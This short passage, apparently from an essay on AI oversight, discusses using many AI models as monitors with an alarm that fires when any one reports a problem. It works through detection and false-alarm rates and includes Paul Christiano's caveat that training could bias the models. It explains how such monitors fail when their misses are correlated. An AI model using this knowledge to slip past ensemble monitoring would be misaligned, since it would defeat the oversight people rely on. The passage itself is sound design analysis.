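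Raising an alarm when at least one model reports a problem differs from a disagreement flag because it also responds when all the models report one. It still fails when none of them does. If each of 20 models detects a theft 30% of the time and their misses are independent, at least one will detect it 99.9% of the time, but the rate stays at 30% if they all miss the same thefts.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, broadly agreed with the proposal but added that it works only if training hasn't pushed any of the models to report something alarming or to differ for the sake of differing. Diversity training can do this. Even without it, false alarms increase with the number of models. If each of the 20 models wrongly reports a theft on 1% of ordinary days and their errors are independent, someone will have to check the vault on about 18% of those days.
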